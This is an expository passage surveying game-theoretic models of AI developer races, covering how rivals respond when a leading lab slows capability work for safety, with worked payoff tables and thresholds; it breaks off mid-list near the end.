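# How rival AI developers respond when a frontier leader slows capability work for safety

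## What a safety slowdown is and what rivals can do about it

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They do capability work, which makes the systems able to do more, and safety work, which is meant to make the systems behave as intended, keep them contained and detect misbehavior. The leader is the developer with the most capable systems, including those it has not released. Any developer behind it is a follower, and its lead is its margin over the nearest follower, in capability or in time. In a safety slowdown, the leader slows its capability work to let safety work catch up.

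In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks while it tightened its safeguards. How much a slowdown like this achieves depends on what rivals do in the meantime. The economists Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that a firm may refuse to slow because it expects a rival to press ahead, but also that rivals who want to avoid the same disaster can end up restraining each other. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, so the law leaves rivals mostly free to choose how they respond.

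### Forms of slowdown

A developer can slow down without stopping by pacing its work, so that capability grows only as fast as safety work advances. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that under pacing, companies continue training but take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

A leading developer can slow down in four ways, which differ in what it gives up. It can pause a training run, which stops that model from improving but leaves existing models as capable as before. It can delay the next run, which has no immediate effect but leads to a weaker or later model months on. It can finish a model and withhold it, which gives up sales but not capability, because its own staff can still use the model, including for research on its successor. Or it can move researchers, computing power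 and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) from capability work to safety work, so that capability still grows, but more slowly. OpenAI's August measures combined several of these approaches, putting its largest planned run on hold and giving safety workloads priority on its newly secured machines.

Rivals see a developer's products and announcements, but very little of this directly. A paused run, a postponed run and a reassigned team are all invisible from outside until a release comes late. A withheld model is just as hard to see unless the developer talks about it. Anthropic did so in April 2026 when it described what its unreleased Claude Mythos model could do, as Axios recounts in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Developers can also devote substantial resources to safety without rivals seeing it. OpenAI said its new monitoring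 uses roughly 20% of the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, a figure nobody outside could have worked out.

An announcement is of limited help. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relayed some readers' suspicion that "paused for safety" could become a cover story for training runs that were going badly, and observed that outsiders can hardly tell the two apart. The whole problem therefore depends on visibility, meaning how much developers know about each other's true capabilities and how soon they know it. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access, so that someone other than the company can say whether it has kept its commitments.

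### Four responses

A follower that learns of a slowdown can speed up its own capability work (pursuit), continue at the same pace, or slow down because the leader has (matching). It can also act on intelligence about the lead, either by adjusting its plans or by targeting the leader's systems.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is convenient for comparing these. Each developer chooses a speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing at full speed). The frontier is the capability of the leading developer. The safety threshold is the level of capability that current methods can handle, and it rises at its own steady rate. The danger depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold. During a pause, existing systems therefore continue to pose a danger, which shrinks as the threshold rises towards their level of capability.

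In a hypothetical example, the leader is at 12, the follower is at 9, and the safety threshold is at 10 and rises by half a point a month. If the leader pauses, the threshold reaches 12 in four months.

- Under pursuit, at one point a month, the follower draws level after three months, when the threshold has only reached 11.5. The lead has gone. If the follower keeps going, the frontier starts to rise again, and by the fourth month it stands a full point above the threshold, where it would otherwise have stood exactly on it.
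- At an unchanged pace of half a point a month, the follower needs six months to draw level. Safety catches up first, and the leader still has a lead of one point when it does.
- With matching, the leader gets its four months and keeps all three points.

So pursuit spoils the pause when a follower at full speed can close the lead before safety work catches up. If the lead had been five points instead of three, the same follower at full speed would still have been one point behind when safety caught up. This is one reason intelligence about the lead matters. A follower has something to gain from sprinting if it knows the lead is small, but may decide that sprinting is hopeless if it knows the lead is large. A follower that was already racing can't speed up, so pursuit is the same as keeping its current pace.

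This way of counting makes the strong assumption that a follower adds nothing to the danger until it reaches the frontier. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of an AI race, each developer can instead skip safety precautions to go faster, but then runs its own risk of a setback or disaster. If such accidents can hurt everyone, a follower adds to the danger as soon as it starts pursuing the leader, however far behind it is. The chance of an accident that harms every developer, whoever causes it, is a shared disaster risk. Much of the disagreement about slowdowns is over whether that risk comes only from the most advanced system or from every careless developer.

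Rivals can also target the leader's systems. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a paper on rivalry between states over artificial general intelligence (AI at least as able as the best humans across all cognitive work), lists the options of a party that is falling behind. It can steal the leader's model, distil it by training its own model on the leader's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. Theft can erase a lead overnight without advancing the frontier, but it puts the dangerous system in the hands of a second party that has made no promise to be careful with it. Sabotage may hold the frontier back, but it risks military escalation.

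### Equilibrium, and two different games

Whether a follower will match or pursue depends on what it expects to gain, which game theory represents as payoffs. The table below uses payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, relabelled for a leader and a follower, with the leader's payoff first in each cell. Only the ranking of the numbers matters, not their size.

| | Follower slows | Follower races |
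|---|---|---|
| **Leader slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Leader races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If both slow, either could get 4 instead of 3 by racing, so mutual slowing is not an equilibrium. If only one slows, it gets 0 and could get 2 by racing. If both race, a player that slows alone falls from 2 to 0, so neither gains by changing. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people in the industry commonly describe their position this way. In July 2026, Axios applied the name to a petition whose signatories, staff at the leading companies, said that no single developer could risk slowing alone.

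Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set this table out in order to reject it. They think that racing carries far more risk than its supporters allow, that coming first may not bring the decisive advantage the supporters expect, and that cooperation brings benefits of its own. Their final payoffs look like this:

| | Follower slows | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader slows** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Leader races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

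Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a player that slows alone sees its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Mutual slowing is now an equilibrium too, because a player that races alone drops from 5 to 3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or, more loosely, a coordination game.

Of the three arguments, the one about the dangers of a mutual race does not by itself give either side a reason to stop. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect its dangers, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. It changes only when racing alone no longer beats slowing together, which depends on how much a developer thinks it would gain by being the only one to race. A developer that expects the winner to dominate everyone else while keeping control of its systems can accept everything said about the dangers of a mutual race and still see a prisoner's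 dilemma.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader races even if it is certain that the follower will slow, so proof of the follower's restraint doesn't help. The leader will slow only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty. In the stag hunt, only doubt about the other player keeps either from slowing. With the numbers above, slowing is the better choice once a player puts the chance that the other will slow above one in three. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) also see a trust dilemma, and they distinguish two remedies on the same basis. Commitment devices change a player's payoffs, while verification only makes defection visible, which is enough when neither side wants to defect first.

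Doubt about whether a rival will hold back can still be enough to prevent a slowdown. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligent system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If the United States considers losing control and Chinese dominance equally bad, it will build the system. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building one below 10%.

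Anthropic has described its preferences in stag-hunt terms. Lawfare quotes the company as saying it expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weak evidence that developers are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also benefits when its rivals slow and so has reason to make the same offer.

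### When restraint invites restraint

The two tables also show how one side's slowdown changes the other's incentives. In the stag hunt, a player that slows rather than races gains 2 if its rival slows and loses 1 if its rival races, so the rival's restraint turns a loss into a gain. The choices are mutually reinforcing, or what economists call strategic complements. In the first table, the player loses 1 by slowing if its rival slows and 2 if its rival races. The rival's restraint reduces the loss but doesn't make slowing worthwhile.

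One developer's slowdown can also give its rival a reason to race. Suppose a mutual race is so dangerous that it is worse than being left behind, with payoffs of 3 for slowing together, 4 for racing alone, 1 for slowing alone and 0 for racing together. A player then loses 1 by slowing if its rival slows and gains 1 by slowing if its rival races, so one player's slowdown is a strategic substitute for the other's. This is the game of chicken. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, associates chicken with brinkmanship, but classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

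Which pattern holds depends on where the danger and the profit come from. If everyone's survival requires every developer to avoid an accident, one developer's caution gives the others more reason to be cautious. Suppose each developer independently has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster if it slows and an 80% chance if it races. A follower's slowdown then raises the chance that both avoid disaster by about 14 percentage points if the leader has slowed, but by only 12 if the leader is racing, because the follower's care achieves less when the leader is more likely to cause a disaster anyway. A developer that slows also gives its rivals less reason to fear being left behind, which makes them more willing to slow. The labour market may spread caution too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible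 practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm's influence, but the mechanism is plausible.

However, a leader's pause makes the world somewhat safer, which lets a follower take risks it would otherwise have thought too great. It also gives the follower a chance to win the race. A follower three months behind can catch up in three months if the leader pauses, but it could never do so just by working harder while the leader continued at full speed.

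Symmetrical payoff tables mislead when the leader and follower respond differently to each other. The leader may want to slow only if the follower does, while the follower wants to race if the leader slows and give up if the leader doesn't. In that case no cell of the table is an equilibrium, because one of them always has a reason to switch.

### What the evidence can show

Much of the literature relies on this kind of reasoning because observations are scarce. *To regulate or not* says it uses a model because the effects of a new technology are hard to foresee until its development is well advanced, and because data on an AI race did not yet exist. A formal model can show that a result follows from its assumptions, for instance that restraint is possible without a government to enforce it. It can also show in which direction a change in risk or visibility moves the result, but it cannot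 show that real developers have the payoffs it assigns to them.

Experiments with human players test whether people choose as the theory predicts, but the experimenter still sets the payoffs. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always take the unsafe option can each expect a payoff of 68, before counting the risk of a disaster that wipes out everything a player has earned. Two players who always play safe can each expect 59. Unsafe play by both is therefore worse than safe play by both only if the risk of disaster, which the experimenter also sets, is above about 13%.

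*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares language models with people in a race game of this type. The comparison is relevant to how AI systems might advise or act in a race, but only indirectly to how a company's board would act.

Tabletop exercises, in which participants act as companies and governments in a scenario, can reveal options that a two-by-two table leaves out, such as theft or an appeal to the state. They are too few and too dependent on their scripts to show how often rivals would choose each option. Precedents from other fields have real stakes and known outcomes, but they involve a different technology.

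The record of AI developers is the most direct evidence, but also the hardest to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry saw the training pauses at both Anthropic and OpenAI that summer as a direct result of the same open letter on pacing. If they were right, the two rivals slowed at about the same time because of the letter, not to match each other.

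## One-shot race models: enmity, the number of rivals and knowledge of capabilities

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) combines the size of the lead, the number of rivals and doubt about who is ahead in a single model, all of which a two-by-two payoff table leaves out. Several later papers extend or dispute this model. Each developer makes one choice, how careful to be, and all of them choose at the same time. The model therefore cannot show how a follower reacts to a slowdown, but it can show how careful a leader can be before a follower has reason to overtake it.

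### The model

Several developers race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so the one with the highest c − s wins the race. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

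A developer's payoff is 1 if its own system succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if anyone's system causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much worse a developer rates a rival's safe success than its own. A developer with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 rates a rival's safe success as badly as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, which would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's success.

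Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a capability lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of what a developer could gain by dropping every precaution. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When µ is small, developers differ little in skill and the least careful one tends to win, but when µ is large, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

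### How much care a lead buys

Suppose that capabilities are public and the leader is D ahead of its nearest follower. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can finish first only by going below s − D, because it has to make up the whole lead by taking fewer precautions. Its system then works with a probability of almost s − D, which is also its expected payoff. A follower that stays behind gets 1 − e if the leader's system works, so its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if

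s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader therefore stays ahead as long as its safety level is no higher than D/e. Since it prefers a safe win to a risky one, it raises its safety to that limit. The winner's safety is D/e, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower is just behind, with a safety level of 0.2. Its expected payoff is 0.2 if it overtakes and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it stays behind, so it gains nothing by overtaking. With an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing from coming second, so it drops all its precautions. The leader can then stay ahead only with a safety level of at most 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

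If the leader raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.5 at an enmity of 0.5, the follower, still at 0.2, wins. The chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%, and the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.1. In this model, a leader can't make the race safer by choosing a higher safety level than its lead allows. It needs a longer lead or a less hostile follower. Doubling the lead would raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and so would halving the enmity.

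A leader whose lead is larger than the enmity can lose some of that lead and still be completely safe. With a lead of 0.7 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, it could lose 0.2 without having to take less care.

D/e is also the best a leader can hope for, because it assumes the follower takes no more risk than its interests justify. If the follower recklessly dropped all its precautions, the leader would be held to 0.2 even at an enmity of 0.5, because it would still have to finish ahead of the follower.

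### What developers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for developers that know only their own capability, and for developers that don't know even that.

A developer with no information has to pick one safety level, s, for every situation it might be in. If it lowers s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But with n developers, it would have won anyway in one case in n, and in that case lowering s adds the same small amount of risk. The benefit and harm balance at s = µ/(en).

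With private information, each developer chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), where c is its own capability, so weaker developers take more risks. In both cases, safety cannot exceed 1.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that developers might turn out to have.

| Maximum capability µ | Developers | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
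|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Higher enmity never lowers the risk, and a greater weight on skill never raises it. Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when developers lack knowledge of capabilities. A developer that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions in just the races where cutting them matters, while one that doesn't know is equally cautious in every race, including many it would have won comfortably.

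Public information is more dangerous than private information when skill matters a lot. Under private information, a reckless winner is likely only if every developer happens to be weak, which becomes very rare as the range of skill widens, whereas under public information it is enough for the top two to be close in skill, which remains fairly common. Public information is safer when both skill and enmity matter little, as in the first row.

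This result doesn't support secrecy about slowdowns, because it concerns information about capability. Nobody in the model observes how careful anyone else is, so the result doesn't bear on whether followers should be able to verify a leader's restraint. Total ignorance of capability is also hard to picture now. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the real situation, because researchers didn't know how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Developers that test their own models all the time are nearer to the private-information case. Models in which rivals can react to what they see also partly favour more visibility.

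### More rivals

Adding a developer raises the risk when capabilities are public because it makes a close second more likely. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so it halves when the field grows from two developers to five. Extra developers also raise the risk when no one has information about capabilities, except where everyone is already completely safe.

Private information is the exception, because adding developers can then lower the chance of disaster. With µ at 4 and an enmity of 0.5, that chance is 4.7% with two developers, about 3% with three or four, 4% with five and 12.5% with seven. Only weak developers take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. But each developer also takes more risk as its rivals multiply, and beyond four developers this second effect is stronger. Armstrong and colleagues don't think the exception is of much practical use. They recommend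 encouraging groups to merge, and note that splitting a group up would help only if the new groups could somehow forget each other's capabilities.

Their model treats a developer's capability as given, regardless of how many rivals it has. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes a limited stock of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger part of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

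They also find a critical number of firms above which AGI is so dangerous that a firm can expect to lose, rather than gain, from achieving it. The firms still race, and Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. When there are many firms, a leader could therefore fully convince its followers that the technology is dangerous and still not slow them down.

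The same threshold determines how extra resources affect safety. They always bring AGI closer, but with few firms they can also make it safer, because a firm with more resources can increase both speed and safety. Restricting developers' computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when few firms are competing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each new lab brings its own computing power instead of splitting a fixed pool, and each lab chooses what fraction of it to devote to capability research. That fraction is 11% with two labs, 50% with three, and 95%, the most the model allows, with four. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. As labs are added, that share shrinks and each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. The levels mean little, since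 the 75% for three labs is an assumption borrowed from a scenario, but the direction is the same as with a fixed pool. If each new lab also adds a danger of its own, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rose in every case calculated, up to five labs.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), which Polborn wrote before co-writing the fixed-pool model, reaches the opposite result. In this earlier model, every developer ends up with a working product, looser restrictions make a product stronger, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted product. A single developer is the safest arrangement, and two rivals can be the worst. With more rivals, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins, so developers gain less from loosening restrictions. Polborn's condition for a cautious equilibrium implies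 that two rivals are worse than three if the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe, both compared with losing without a catastrophe. In Armstrong's terms, this is an enmity below one half.

This holds only if an additional developer adds no danger unless it is the most reckless of all. If each developer could cause an accident independently, more developers mean more chances of an accident, and the benefit Polborn found has to outweigh that added risk. Because several developers now run powerful systems at the same time, the case that more rivals mean more risk looks stronger.

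In Polborn's model, only the least careful developer affects the danger, so a leader that is more careful than even one rival loses strength without improving safety. In equilibrium, all developers are equally careful, and the one that most wants to win determines how careful they are, even if it is a follower.

### Sharing the prize

Enmity limits how much care a leader can take, so reducing it is an obvious remedy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied a more mechanical method, the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed the year before. Under such a clause, developers promise to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes.

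The clause narrows the gap between winning and losing. The winner keeps less, and the losers get something they value, because some of the money goes to causes they care about. How much they value it depends on what Bova and colleagues call donation enmity, w. At 0, a developer likes the donation as much as keeping the money, and at 1 it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. If the winner gives away a share t of the prize, developers behave as if their enmity were

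e × (1 − t)/(1 − tw).

Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.4. If developers pledge to give away half the prize, effective enmity falls to about 0.31 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. If they pledge about 71%, effective enmity falls to 0.2, which equals the lead, and the leader can be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff also rises from 0.4 to 0.71. Without a pledge, it would keep the whole prize if it won but would face a 60% chance of disaster. With the 71% pledge, it is certain to win safely, and the share it keeps and the share it gives away are together worth 0.71 to it.

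Joining an agreement becomes more attractive as the race gets more dangerous, because there is more risk to remove. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe already would therefore gain nothing by signing and would lose part of the prize.

Bova and colleagues let the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed, which removes the fear of being the only one bound by it. Enforcement is harder because, as they acknowledge, a developer that wins on this scale may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The model also assumes that the prize is divisible, like money, but a promise to donate the profits will not much reassure a follower that mainly fears what a rival would do with control of the technology.

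### What happens if the leader chooses first

All of this assumes that the developers choose simultaneously. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that a static race like Armstrong's leaves out what rivals observe and how they coordinate over time. A small change to the order of moves shows how much the results depend on simultaneous choice. Suppose the leader announces a binding safety level and the follower then responds. The lead is again 0.2 and enmity 0.5.

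| Leader's safety | Follower's response | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | stays behind | 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | wins with 0.3 | 70% | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | wins with 0.4 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | wins with 0.6 | 40% | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | wins with 0.8 | 20% | 0.40 |

The follower overtakes once the leader's safety level exceeds 0.4, but it cuts its own safety only as far as it needs to. If the leader has publicly given up speed, the follower can win without taking many risks. The world becomes more dangerous if the leader is slightly more cautious, but much safer if the leader is far more cautious and loses the race as a result. At these values the leader is indifferent between the two ends of the table. With a lead of only 0.1, it would do better to commit to complete safety and lose, for a payoff of 0.45, than to stay ahead, for a payoff of 0.2.

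This depends on there being only one follower. If another developer is 0.1 behind the first follower, those two are in a close race once the leader drops back. The first follower can then maintain a safety level of only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80% instead of 20%. A leader that drops back therefore lowers the risk if the next developer is well ahead of the rest, and raises it otherwise.

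Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that commitment can help. In their model, as UChicago Harris describes it, if one company can convince the others that it will invest more in safety and move more cautiously, they should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

Gan finds that whether rivals also slow down depends on how many labs there are and how much the prize matters. When one lab holds back a little, its rivals become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But if each still has less than an even chance of winning, getting closer to even also makes an extra month's head start more valuable, which is a reason to speed up. With n labs, the first effect is larger if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. With two labs, any prize meets this condition, so the rival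 always slows somewhat. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times that amount, and with four, more than eight times. A small slowdown is therefore most likely to make other labs slow too when the leader has only one serious rival.

Committing to a slowdown is the difficult part in practice, because outsiders can't easily see one and the leader can end it whenever it likes. A single announcement also differs from a race over time, such as the one Fudenberg and Koh model, in which each firm can change its speed at every date.

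### Who suffers from a disaster

Armstrong's model gives every developer a payoff of 0 after a disaster, so it assumes that the accident hurts the other developers as badly as the one responsible. The disaster need not be human extinction. Bova and colleagues observe that an accident leading to a complete ban on the technology would fit the same payoffs.

The leader could be more careful if an accident on its part didn't also reduce the follower's payoff to zero. Suppose the follower would still have a payoff of 0.2, perhaps because regulators shut down only the company at fault. Staying behind is then worth more to the follower, and with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to about 0.57 before the follower would overtake. Sharing the danger therefore makes rivals less cautious in this model, because a follower that would be ruined by the leader's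 accident anyway loses less by taking the risk itself.

Race models differ on how much the severity of a disaster matters. In Armstrong's model, enmity measures how bad a developer considers a rival's success compared with a disaster. The worse a developer thinks a disaster would be, the smaller its enmity and the more care the leader can take, so persuading followers of the danger should help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when developers choose to deploy AGI and finds no such effect. The risk enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out of the decision about timing, so even a much worse catastrophe would not deter anyone. The models differ in whether a follower thinks it can avoid disaster by staying behind. If it expects the leader to take the same risk anyway, a warning gives it no reason to hold back.

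### When a slowdown uses up the lead

In Armstrong's model, each developer's capability is fixed, so precautions make a developer finish later without reducing its lead in capability. A real slowdown can eliminate that lead, because the follower keeps improving while the leader works on safety.

With an enmity of 0.5, each 0.1 of lead the leader loses by slowing down lowers the highest safety level it can maintain afterwards by 0.2. If its lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, that maximum falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A pause that loses that much lead is worthwhile only if it produces something lasting, such as a method that makes systems safer without slowing their development. Theft can also wipe out a lead, so a leader that plans to give up part of its lead for safety has even more reason to protect the rest.

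## Models in which leader and follower each choose to race or hold back

Whether a follower matches a leader's slowdown depends largely on how bad it thinks a disaster would be and how far behind it is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how severe a disaster has to be before each side prefers to hold back. They model two states trying to build superintelligence, such as the United States and China, but the same calculation works for companies. Each state either races or pauses, whereas Armstrong's model also allows intermediate levels of care.

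### The choice between racing and pausing

The leader has a lead of Δ, and σ sets how much luck there is in the race. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

With no lead this is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the lead grows relative to σ.

A state that pauses builds a completely safe system. A state that races builds one that works safely with probability s, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85, basing the 15% risk of disaster on surveys of AI researchers. Skipping precautions saves time, so a state that races while its rival pauses gains 1 − s, or 0.15, on that rival. This multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ.

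If no disaster occurs, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A disaster gives both states −C. Only the winner's choice affects the risk of disaster, so a state that races and loses does not add to it.

The term "pause" is misleading because a state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence. Pausing in this model therefore means slow, completely safe development rather than a moratorium, under which nobody would get the prize. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so somebody always builds superintelligence. This conflicts with Roussel and colleagues' interpretation of σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

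The model's real departure from Armstrong's is the all-or-nothing choice. The paper also presents the freedom to make a disaster very harmful as a departure, but C and W affect the choices only through W/(1 + C), which is the same thing as Armstrong's enmity.

### A worked case

Suppose that the lead and σ are both 0.15 and that the winner takes everything (W = 1), so losing is worth 0.

| | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
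|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 73% | 0% |
| Only the leader pauses | 50% | 7.5% |
| Only the follower pauses | 88% | 13% |
| Both race | 73% | 15% |

If the follower is racing, a leader that pauses halves the chance of disaster but loses its whole advantage. Its expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.075C if it pauses and 0.62 − 0.15C if it races, so it prefers to pause when C exceeds 1.62.

If the leader has paused, the follower's expected payoff from also pausing is 0.27. If it races instead, it wins half the time and its expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.075C. It prefers to pause once C exceeds 2.08, meaning that a disaster is worse than losing by about twice as much as winning is better than losing.

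| Cost of disaster, C | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.62 | races | races |
| 1.62 to 2.08 | pauses | races |
| 2.08 to 6.12 | pauses | pauses, but would race if the leader raced |
| Above 6.12 | pauses | pauses whatever the leader does |

The leader's slowdown causes the follower's only in the third row. In the second row, the leader pauses even though it knows the follower will take advantage.

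In the first row, both states would be better off pausing together than racing together. For any C above 0.13, the leader would pause if it could count on the follower to do the same. But the follower would race if the leader paused, so a promise from the leader doesn't help, though a binding commitment from the follower would.

For other values, two thresholds determine the outcome. The leader pauses against a racing follower if C is at least

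sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1,

and the follower pauses along with the leader if C is at least

W(1 − e^(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1.

Mutual racing is an equilibrium when C is below the leader's threshold, and a mutual pause is an equilibrium when C is at or above the follower's threshold. If C is at least the leader's threshold but below the follower's, only the leader pauses.

### How the size of the lead matters

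With σ still at 0.15 and the winner still taking everything, the thresholds change with the lead as follows.

| Lead | Leader pauses against a racing follower if C is at least | Follower matches a pause if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | 1.11 |
| 0.15 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 2.71 |

A longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing to match. If the two are level, any cost between 1.11 and 3.87 produces a stag hunt, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, so trust can be enough to end the race. Once the lead exceeds about 0.13, no cost produces a stag hunt, and over a range of costs the leader pauses alone.

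The further behind the follower is, the harder it is to persuade to hold back, because racing increases a small chance of winning proportionally more than a large one. Its recklessness also does harm only if it wins, which is unlikely when it is far behind. In this model, a follower never gives up just because the lead is too long.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a distant follower gives up. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge at random, and in each period each state decides whether to deploy a technology now or wait to understand it better. The most powerful version a state can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster. Only a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk, so a weak follower that deploys earlier takes on a lot of danger for a small chance of winning.

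In a simplified example, winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, where e is enmity. Suppose the follower is certain to lose if it waits. An attempt with a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster is then worthwhile if enmity is above 0.25. If the chance of winning is only 5%, with the same chance of disaster, enmity has to be above 0.67. In the full model, the follower might also catch up, which makes waiting more attractive.

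The most dangerous follower is therefore a hostile one that is close enough to win by gambling but not by being careful. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally capable system more safely, and the shared risk of disaster falls. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower waits while it is behind, and the risk rises when it catches up. So a slowdown that lets a rival catch up could make a very hostile race safer and a milder one more dangerous.

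A follower that gambles usually takes more risk than the leader, but it can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may deploy its own riskiest version to win before the follower causes a disaster. A leader is also more willing to wait if it expects both developers to be cautious once the follower catches up, since losing its lead then does it less harm. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the leader holds back completely once the riskiest version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. With an enmity of 0.6, it still deploys a safer version even when the riskiest version's chance of causing a disaster is close to 50%.

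In Stafford and colleagues' model, research continues at a constant rate, whatever the states deploy. The results therefore apply more to a leader that withholds a finished system than to one that pauses training.

A leader may also be able to trade for the follower's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower falls within certain limits.

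### Where the incentive to race comes from

Gan breaks the incentive to race into parts. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives labs more time to learn how to make their systems safe. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard (roughly the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe) before a lab will accept it.

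With three labs, the required reduction is about 8.3% for each month of delay, made up of:

- 0.25% for discounting, because a lab values later profits less
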